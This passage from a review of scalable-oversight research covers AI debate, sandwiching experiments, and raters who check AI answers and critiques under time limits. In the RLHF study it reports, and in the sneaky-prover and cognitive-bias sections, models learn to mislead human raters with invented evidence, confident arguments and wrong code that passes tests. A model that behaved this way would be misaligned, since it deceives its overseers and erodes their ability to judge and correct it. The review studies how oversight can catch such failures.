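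More rounds would not have fixed the most common problem, which was missing evidence. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. Judge inattention, which more time might well reduce, contributed to 38% of the mistaken debates.

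### Three fixed rounds with AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from judges but fixed every session at three rounds, partly to prevent them from stopping too early. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model generated 16 arguments, and the debate used the one that a second copy rated most persuasive. A transcript could contain at most 900 words, which takes under four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for a story.

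Of 30 trained annotators, 21 were kept as judges, and they made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. In some sessions judges could question the debaters between rounds, and in others they only read a finished transcript. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, and their accuracy in debates was the same whether or not they could ask questions.

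People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. That figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so the 28-point gap between debate and no help is less reliable than the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy.

The benefit did not depend on selecting the most persuasive of many arguments. In an early trial without this selection, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues had, and debate still did better. This makes it more likely that the earlier null result was due to chance or to how the researchers had prompted the model. However, weaker debaters led to less accurate judgements.

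In one trial, roughly tripling the length of the arguments, from 80 to 110 words to between 300 and 350, made little difference to judges' accuracy. In all the trials with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

Most of the remaining errors were outside the judge's control. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer used the story poorly, usually by quoting the wrong passages. More time to reread the transcript would not have shown the judge passages that nobody quoted. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence.

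### Why two studies found nothing and two found a benefit

The four designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text | Full text | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Limit | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per verdict | 0.05 points per extra round | 3 rounds, 900 words |
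| Debate compared with | Story and snippets; story alone | Story and snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy; no help |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | 19 participants, who also debated | 21 of 30 trained annotators |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters; GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Questions | Those with a tempting wrong option | Same collection | Hard half, if all untimed raters were right and more than a sentence or two of context was needed | Similar, if all untimed raters also found them unambiguous |
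| Effect of debate | None over snippets | None | 84% against 74% with human debaters | 88% against 78% |

The results may not conflict, because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues, like Khan's team, asked whether a judge does better with two advisers than with one who may be lying. The quotations are a much tougher baseline than a single adviser, since they already include evidence for the right answer. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges who had the quotations and arguments as well as the story scored 1 to 5 points higher than judges who had only the story.

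Neither study that found a benefit gave human judges the quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This result may not apply to human judges, but it matches the single-turn study, where evidence helped and the arguments built around it did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, likewise attributes the success of debates over hidden stories to the evidence they reveal.

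Access to the story probably matters as well. A judge who can search the text can look for the answer there and ignore the debaters, as many of the crowd workers did. Judges who see only quotations rely on the debaters to choose them, so they benefit more when an opposing debater supplies a missing passage.

The 90-second limit is less convincing as the main reason the arguments failed to help. They still did not help when judges had five minutes, and most judges in the single-turn study finished with time to spare.

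Michael and colleagues suggest two further reasons why their debates worked better. Their judges could ask questions, and their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always risked having a lie exposed in the next round. Khan's results suggest that neither feature is necessary, because judges who asked no questions did as well as judges who asked them, and three fixed rounds were enough. A third round may still be better than two, but none of the studies tested this with human judges.

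Ambiguous questions could have hidden a benefit of debate in the studies by Parrish and colleagues. Both later teams kept only questions that every untimed rater had answered correctly, which removes most questions with a defensible wrong answer. Nobody has run the same debates on filtered and unfiltered questions, so the size of this effect is unknown. Differences in judges' skill are also hard to rule out as an explanation, though the two-turn study used selected judges and found no benefit.

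The different baselines and the judges' lack of access to the story seem to be the best explanations. A good test would give one group of judges the hidden-story debates and another group only the quotations from them, with the same questions and the same amount of time. If the judges who saw only quotations did as well, the benefit of debate would come from having two people search the story for evidence, and raters could skip most of the text.

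### Neither time nor difficulty on its own

None of these studies varied both time and difficulty, so they cannot show how the two combine. Only the pilot of the single-turn study compared time limits, and it compared them across rounds and over a narrow range. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues decided when to stop, so their number of rounds measures the time they took and depends on how hard they found the debate. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with AI judges, whose accuracy in debates did not improve after the second round.

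The questions also varied little in difficulty. Both later teams removed those that a reader could answer from a single sentence, which left no easy questions to compare with the hard ones. An experimenter could randomly assign judges to one, three or six rounds of debate, on some questions that require one sentence of the story and others that require several pages. If extra rounds helped only on the questions that require several pages, that would show that harder questions justify longer debates.

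Hiding the story is also different from giving a judge too little time or too hard a subject. More time would not let the judge read a passage that the debaters leave out, but the judge can understand any passage they do quote, since the stories are in plain English. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. By contrast, a non-chemist judging a chemistry debate may have all the evidence on screen and still not know what it means.

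### Debates about facts the judge does not know

Later studies have used factual questions instead of stories. In the study closest to a specialised task, Rein (2024) had AI models debate computer code in front of people who had never programmed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the findings as mostly negative.

Results were better for health claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, both before and after a three-round session in which GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite scientific sources. Each session took about 11 minutes.

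| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The final 10-point gap between debate and consultancy is the same as in the studies with hidden stories. Here too, much of it comes from the harm a lying consultant can do. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% still had it at the end. The gap was much smaller among sceptical judges and could be due to chance.

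In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters were copies of a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had no hidden text. They argued about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The experiments produced 507 human judgements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

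The 16-point rise is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The debate group started well below chance and 10 points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. With roughly 100 judges per condition, its final accuracy is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing or the consultancy group's accuracy.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not make judges more accurate either. In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, small groups of judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining the judges' separate votes worked better, raising the accuracy of the group's decision from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

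Debaters can also win by exploiting judges' cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed judges' written explanations of their verdicts. Of these, 196 came from debates where one debater had used an argument that exploited a bias, and judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. Some kinds of reasoning were associated with more accurate verdicts, but none, including reasoning from physical evidence, protected judges from the bias.

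## Sandwiching experiments, and whether a hurried reader can stand in for an outmatched one

Judges in the hidden-story debates could have answered the questions if they had been allowed to read the story. Sandwiching experiments instead study raters who lack the ability to judge an answer. The model in these experiments is more capable than the participants but less reliable than the experts who check the results. Some of the experiments use a time limit to create the gap in ability, which makes sense only if a hurried reader behaves like one who couldn't judge the answer even with more time.

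### Non-experts, a model and experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Language models had by then been trained on far more medical text than any doctor could read, including plenty of bad advice. Cotra asked how people who knew less about medicine than the model could get its best medical advice and tell whether they had succeeded.

A sandwiching experiment involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge or skill but does not apply it reliably. The non-experts may train the model, question it or use any other method that doesn't rely on experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts judge the result. For example, people who can't code might try to train a model to write short programs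 as well as one trained by software engineers.

Sandwiching experiments keep the experts out until the end to imitate a future in which AI systems outperform every expert and nobody can look up the answer. In the experiment, though, the experts can still find the mistakes when they check the results. Their check also tests the non-experts' confidence, because the non-experts have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough.

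### Exam questions without a clock and stories with one

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues carried out a simplified version of Cotra's proposal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant from 2022, far weaker than today's.

The researchers used two sets of four-option questions. The first came from MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Participants had no time limit but could not search the web, so their main handicap was a lack of knowledge. The second set came from QuALITY, which asks about stories that usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so they mainly lacked time. The model had the full text of the story.

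Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The results leave out one person from each task:

| | MMLU, no time limit | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
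| Participants with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, estimates from earlier work | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The combined vote gave more weight to participants who were more confident. The "experts" for QuALITY were simply readers without a time limit.

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only 100 questions. The combined vote improved by 12 percentage points on the exam questions, but the true improvement could plausibly be from zero to 24. On the stories it improved by 36 points, with a plausible range of about 24 to 48.

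Participants were still sure of many wrong answers. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 exam questions and was right on 81% of them, so it made about 16 of its 22 errors at maximum confidence. On the stories, it made about 11 of its 14 errors at maximum confidence. Rechecking only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the errors.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of using the model worked. This probably made little difference to the scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

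### The two participants who did not need help

Working alone, one of the five participants on the exam questions scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. On the stories, one participant scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both high scorers for beating the model's best result. They could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

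The exclusions make sense for testing whether the model's help works, since someone who outperforms the model does not count as a non-expert in Cotra's sense. They also change the main result only modestly. If the model had made no difference to the two excluded participants, the average gain across all five would be 15 points instead of 18 on the exam questions, and 23 instead of 28 on the stories.

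The exclusion further weakens the claim that five minutes made the reading task too hard, because the excluded person came close to the accuracy of readers without a time limit. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the limit was too short for the other four, whom the researchers kept partly because they did badly. Including the fifth person raises average unaided accuracy on the stories from 49% to 57%. A sample of five is also too small to show much about how common such readers are. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

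Who takes part may matter as much as a few extra minutes. The four remaining participants scored 48.6% in five minutes, almost the same as the 48.2% that QuALITY's original raters scored in 45 seconds. The two groups answered different samples of questions and had different incentives, so this doesn't show that the extra time was useless. A fairer design would set each person's time limit according to their reading speed, measured beforehand, as the radiology experiment did. Everyone would then be similarly short of time, and the researchers wouldn't have to drop anyone after seeing the scores.

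### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants could have done well on MMLU without catching any of the model's mistakes, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed Bowman's data. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). On the stories, participants sent about the same number of messages for right and wrong answers.

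Longer conversations did not end better, which might suggest that long questioning failed to expose the model's errors. But the number of messages is one measure of time taken, so the pattern may only mean that people asked more about hard questions.

A rough calculation gives the explanation more support. After correcting for guessing, participants working alone knew the answer to 43% of the exam questions. Suppose they answered those themselves and accepted the model's direct answer to the other 57%, and the model was right on 57.2% of these, as it was overall. Their accuracy would be

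0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76,

and the observed figure was 75.4%. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, compared with an observed 76.8%. Questioning the model may therefore have added nothing on the exam questions and a little on the stories. The calculation is generous to the simple strategy, because questions that stumped the participants were probably harder than average for the model too. It also assumes that people always recognise when they know an answer.

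If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on participants knowing things that the model does not. It will shrink as models improve, and a model that already knows everything its users know will gain nothing from their answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a different way to divide the work, in which raters judged only the 611 items on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower. That approach depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its errors, rather than on raters recognising the limits of their own knowledge.

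### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were unlikely to know anything about these subjects that the model did not. All the questions had two options, and the model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one from each subject. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. The instructions recommended methods that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation to look for contradictions. Half the participants also read an argument the model had written for each answer before chatting.

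Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly (p = 0.007). Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and they got 72 of these 192 questions right, so the false positive rate was about 63%. They also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by catching errors.

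Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right option during the chat. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The rest included lucky guesses and answers entered by mistake.

Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave to the model's answer grew by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5.0 for those who had not seen the arguments. They were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, people who saw the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. Making people more sceptical is most useful when the model is often wrong, and in this experiment the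 model was usually right.

### Twenty minutes of research

Study 2 gave participants more time and access to the web. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each option was, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final verdict. Half the participants also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

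The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74% (p = 0.19), about the same as the model's 75%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who earned $15 for each right answer and could research for longer, although few did. The lists failed partly because of their content, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

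After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all the questions, it roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option. But because three in four of the model's answers were right, that average would also have improved if people had become more confident in every answer by the same amount.

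Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Bias may not be the whole explanation. Suppose a wrong answer rests on five claims, four of them true. A rater who has time to check only three, chosen at random, will find all three true 40% of the time. A rater who finds this would have good reason to become more confident, even though the answer is wrong.

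Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that reading the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores. The scores of the 106 may have varied less because they mostly relied on the same model.

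The study shows that non-experts can spend about 20 minutes on a two-option question, with web access, and still do no better than if they had simply trusted the model. It does not show how more or less time would have changed the results, because everyone was asked to aim for about 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing whether extra time helps or harms raters who start out believing the wrong answer. In the drift-diffusion model, extra time would harm them if most of what they found seemed to support that answer.

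### Later experiments with human participants

In a more recent study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met seven requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. They were more accurate with an AI assistant than without it, and usually more accurate than the assistant alone. Checking a case against a stated requirement gives a reviewer something definite to look for, which may be why these reviewers could correct the assistant more often than Recchia's participants could correct GPT-4.

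*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a sandwiching design for software requirements. A user with a rough idea for a website answers a series of short multiple-choice questions, and a model uses the answers to write a detailed specification. Users can also reply that they don't care about a choice or don't understand it. When GPT-5 wrote the specifications, they met 50% of the intended requirements after an ordinary chat and 67% after the multiple-choice questions.

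Those results came from simulated users, with another AI model as the judge. The only real non-expert in the main experiment worked through ten cases, and the specifications improved as this person answered more questions. But the researchers had supplied a set of requirements, so the person already had the information needed to judge the result. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can help someone convey what they want with less effort. It is weaker evidence that the questions can make up for missing expertise.

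Suitable tasks for sandwiching are also becoming harder to find. Sandwiching requires experts who are more reliable than the model, and models have saturated specialist tests such as GPQA. A time limit avoids this problem because a reader who has finished the story can serve as the expert.

### Can a time limit simulate missing ability?

Bowman and colleagues treated both of their tasks as sandwiching, although participants lacked knowledge in one and time in the other. The case for using a time limit this way assumes that the limit removes information the rater needs, that missing information affects a rater the same way as missing skill, and that methods that make up for one will also make up for the other.

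The first premise is well supported for most readers. Nobody reading at an ordinary pace can finish a 5,000-word story in five minutes, and the participants who remained in the experiment scored 45 percentage points below the estimate for people who could read all of it. The main objection is that one participant scored 89%. A time limit does not remove any passage from the story, so a fast reader or a good searcher may still find the one that matters. Experimenters who want to be sure that readers lack the information can hide the text, as in two of the debate studies.

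Missing information and missing skill can produce similar scores. On both of Bowman's tasks, participants working alone got about half the questions right, and the model could tell them things they couldn't have worked out with the time or knowledge they had. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe users as weak supervisors because they lack time and energy as well as expertise.

But a hurried reader knows they haven't read most of the story, and would understand the decisive passage if they saw it. A novice, like the rater in the lease example who had never heard of the statute, may not know that anything is missing.

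Participants' confidence on Bowman's two tasks gives this objection partial support:

| | Confidence alone | Accuracy alone | Confidence with the model | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no time limit | 54% | 57% | 80% | 75% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 38% | 49% | 75% | 77% |

Working alone, the people answering exam questions were about as confident as they should have been, so they were generally aware of their ignorance. The hurried readers were underconfident, perhaps because they had seen how much they were leaving out. More importantly, once the model was involved, people became overconfident on the exam questions, while their confidence on the stories closely matched their accuracy. With only four participants per task, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that novices found it harder to tell when the model was wrong.

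Participants also checked the model differently on the two tasks. On the stories, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the text to see whether the quotation was real. When the model only paraphrased, they could search for a name or an object it had mentioned. On the exam questions, they had nothing outside the conversation to check against, so they asked for definitions, put each option to the model separately and looked for contradictions, all checks that a consistently wrong model would have passed.

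This weakens the third premise. The best support for that premise is that the same simple method, chatting with the model, raised accuracy on both tasks. But participants could have improved on the exam questions entirely by deferring to the model, and chatting did not help Recchia's participants outperform the model when they had little knowledge of their own to add. A method that works by helping people find the right passage may not help someone who can't interpret it.

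Debate experiments show a similar pattern. Debate helped judges who could not see a story, but gave mostly negative results when non-programmers judged code. For technical discoveries, Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related subtopics, but the increase on those subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

A method that fails under a five-minute limit might still help an outmatched rater who has an hour, because asking questions and reading arguments takes time. On the story questions, which had a five-minute limit, Bowman's participants restarted the conversation only once in every ten questions on average, compared with twice per question on the exam. Hardly any of them asked the model about the answer options one by one on the stories.

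Limiting reading time is a reasonable way to simulate long tasks, where the rater could understand the evidence but can't get through it all, and a poor way to simulate specialised ones. Experimenters could measure the mismatch on specialised tasks by giving the same legal questions to lawyers with a short time limit and to non-lawyers with no limit. They would adjust the lawyers' limit until both groups were equally accurate without help, then give both the same assistant, with some of its answers wrong. If the lawyers caught many more of the wrong answers, hurried experts would be a misleading stand-in for novices, even though both groups scored the same without help.

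## Checking AI answers and AI-written critiques under a time limit

Raters who help train AI systems usually judge a finished answer with no opposing debater to expose its flaws, and they often have only a few minutes. A second AI model could help by describing the flaws in a written critique, but then someone has to judge whether the critique is any good.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

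*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well raters judged a model's output before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had three minutes with the question, the argument and the full story. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

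The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten programmers were computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The researchers had screened both groups with a trial, dropping people who agreed blindly with the model or tested programs carelessly.

During training, an automatic score replaced the human raters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' replies. For the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest official tests for the problem. The researchers chose two simple tests because raters in a pilot had written only two or three per program.

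| | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on Khan's judges | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's output after training, although its accuracy barely improved. With the first reward model, readers did worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise in those rates.

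The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 wrong answers. If the judgements are independent, the 24-point increase in the first row could plausibly be from 11 to 37 points, and the 18-point increase for programs could be from 5 to 32. But most individual raters got worse, including 71% and 76% of the readers in the two comparisons and nine of the ten programmers.

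Raters' comments suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively chosen evidence looked more relevant. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the official tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58%, but it was so clearly laid out that raters easily found the mistake.

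### How much of the error came from the time limit

Lower effort does not explain why raters became less accurate. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training. Programmers' average time rose from 540 to 558 of the 600 seconds allowed, and they wrote slightly more tests.

The time limits were tight. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through 750 words in three minutes, or 15% of a 5,000-word story, and raters spent part of that time reading the model's argument. Programmers who used more than nine of their ten minutes on average must often have been close to the limit when they decided.

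Wen and colleagues did not test a group with a longer time limit or no limit, so their study cannot show how much of the error the limits caused. QuALITY provides a rough comparison for the reading task. Its untimed raters, who had four options and no help, agreed with the gold label 91% of the time, so lack of time probably caused most of the errors readers made before training. There is no such comparison for programs, and some of the students may have lacked the skill to think of the unusual input that would make a program fail.

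The cause of the increase after training is harder to identify. A misleading argument might fool only people who can't check it, in which case the increase would shrink as raters got more time. Or its reasoning might fool even people who had read the whole story.

An experimenter could test whether the arguments work because raters are hurried by randomly giving raters 3 or 30 minutes to check output from before and after training. At 3 minutes, the false positive rate in the first comparison rose from 41% to 65%. If it rose only from 10% to 12% at 30 minutes, the arguments would have worked mostly because raters were hurried. If it rose from 20% to 44%, extra time would have made raters more accurate, but training would still have raised the rate by the same 24 percentage points.

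### A dispute over how the models were trained

In 2025, three researchers who had planned to build on the study published a critique of it instead. They found that the code for the reading task cut every story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average story's length. Most of the questions could not be answered from so little text, so training gave the model little incentive to answer correctly. When the critics reran the training, the model came to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

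The reward model had even less information. Its input was the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so an invented quotation could earn as much reward as a real one if it sounded right.

The critics then repeated the training with the full story, but only for the version based on Chatbot Arena, using a newer model that could take in long texts and reason step by step. This time the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. When they shortened the story again, accuracy ended up much lower but did not fall during training, whereas it had fallen in the original setup. The missing text was therefore probably not the whole explanation, and the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning may also have mattered.

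This partial replication covered one of the three comparisons and used no human raters. The programming result seems more robust. The code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

In their reply, the original authors said that training code often truncates long texts and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article, and they noted that debate experiments also hide the story from judges. The critics objected that the paper had mentioned neither choice.

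The reply is only partly convincing. A hurried reader can still search the story for a quotation, as the study's raters could. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates never saw the story, but they could tell which quotations were genuine because the software marked them. A reward model that has no text and no way to verify a quotation therefore imitates both the hurried reader and these judges poorly.

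The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It affects the measurements of rater error much less, because the raters did see these answers and approved more of the wrong ones. Regardless of how the model came to write the answers, the measurements show how badly people can judge a persuasive wrong answer when they have three minutes.

### Answers that are easier or harder to check

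The way an answer is written can change how many errors raters make within the same time limit. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that it would accept. They repeated these steps so that the verifier was trained on new kinds of misleading solutions each round.

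People with limited time then judged the solutions. As the provers' training went on, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. A company could therefore train its model to write like the helpful prover and reduce errors without paying for more rating time.

The sneaky prover's results suggest a risk in training on approval alone. The helpful prover was rewarded only when its solution was both correct and accepted. A model rewarded for acceptance whether or not it is right has some of the same incentives as the sneaky prover.

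Tone can mislead raters too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements of which errors an answer contained, and that people preferred the more assertive answers. Raters also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency in their overall preference scores. The paper includes preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

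A tight time limit could make this worse, because a rater notices a confident tone in the first sentence but may need several minutes to check a fact. This is a conjecture, since the experiment varied the wording but not the time limit.

### Why a critique needs two checks

Critiques appeal to researchers because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Suppose an AI system summarises a 20-page report of a drug trial and gets the number of patients wrong. A rater who has a critique that mentions this error can look up the number and confirm the mistake in a minute.

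But the critique may have missed a more serious flaw, such as a claim in the summary that the drug is safe for pregnant women, when the trial excluded them. To judge the critique properly, a rater must check both whether the stated flaw is real and whether the critique missed a worse one. The second check can take as long as judging the summary without a critique. In the search model described earlier, a rater needs only about two minutes to read the page that a critique cites, but 92 minutes for a 90% chance of finding one flaw in 20 pages.

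A rater who has time only to check for false statements will favour critiques that are true but trivial. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of two critiques of one faulty program. The first describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the second makes two minor complaints, both true. This rater would choose the second critique and leave the serious bug in place.

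Critiques that report no flaws are the hardest to judge quickly, because the rater has no stated flaw to check and has to search the answer for one.

### Planted flaws in summaries, with no time limit

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters received a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of it, and wrote down as many flaws as they could find. Half also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

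Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Raters found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the true improvement could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points.

The raters had no time limit. Their instructions were to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, yet unaided raters missed almost three-quarters of the planted flaws. They may have stopped early to save effort, or read the flaws without recognising them. Either way, they misjudged when they had looked long enough. Critiques barely changed how long raters took, so they probably helped by directing raters' attention to the right places.

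The writer of each misleading summary also judged whether the raters' criticisms of it were valid. The writers accepted 71% of the criticisms from raters who had help and 73% from those who did not. Raters and writers therefore disagreed more than a quarter of the time about whether a stated flaw was real. These figures do not measure whether the raters missed a worse flaw.

With help, raters made more valid and more invalid criticisms, while the share that were valid stayed about the same. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Combined with the percentages above, this implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A company that used these criticisms to mark down answers would catch more real faults but also penalise more imaginary ones.

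The critiques made raters harsher on summaries that had no planted flaw and were written by the same model as the critiques. Raters criticised 78% of these summaries with the critiques and 54% without them, and the average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no gold label for these scores, so it isn't clear how much of the added harshness was deserved.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can sometimes detect that an answer is poor without being able to identify the problem in a written critique. Raters should therefore not treat a lack of criticism as evidence that an answer is sound.

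### Fifty minutes to review a program

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied code rather than summaries. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. To obtain gold labels, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each one. The contractors had to choose bugs that a model critic had missed in at least one of three attempts, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

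Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT nevertheless caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. They took about fifty minutes per review, five times as long as Wen's raters were allowed per program.

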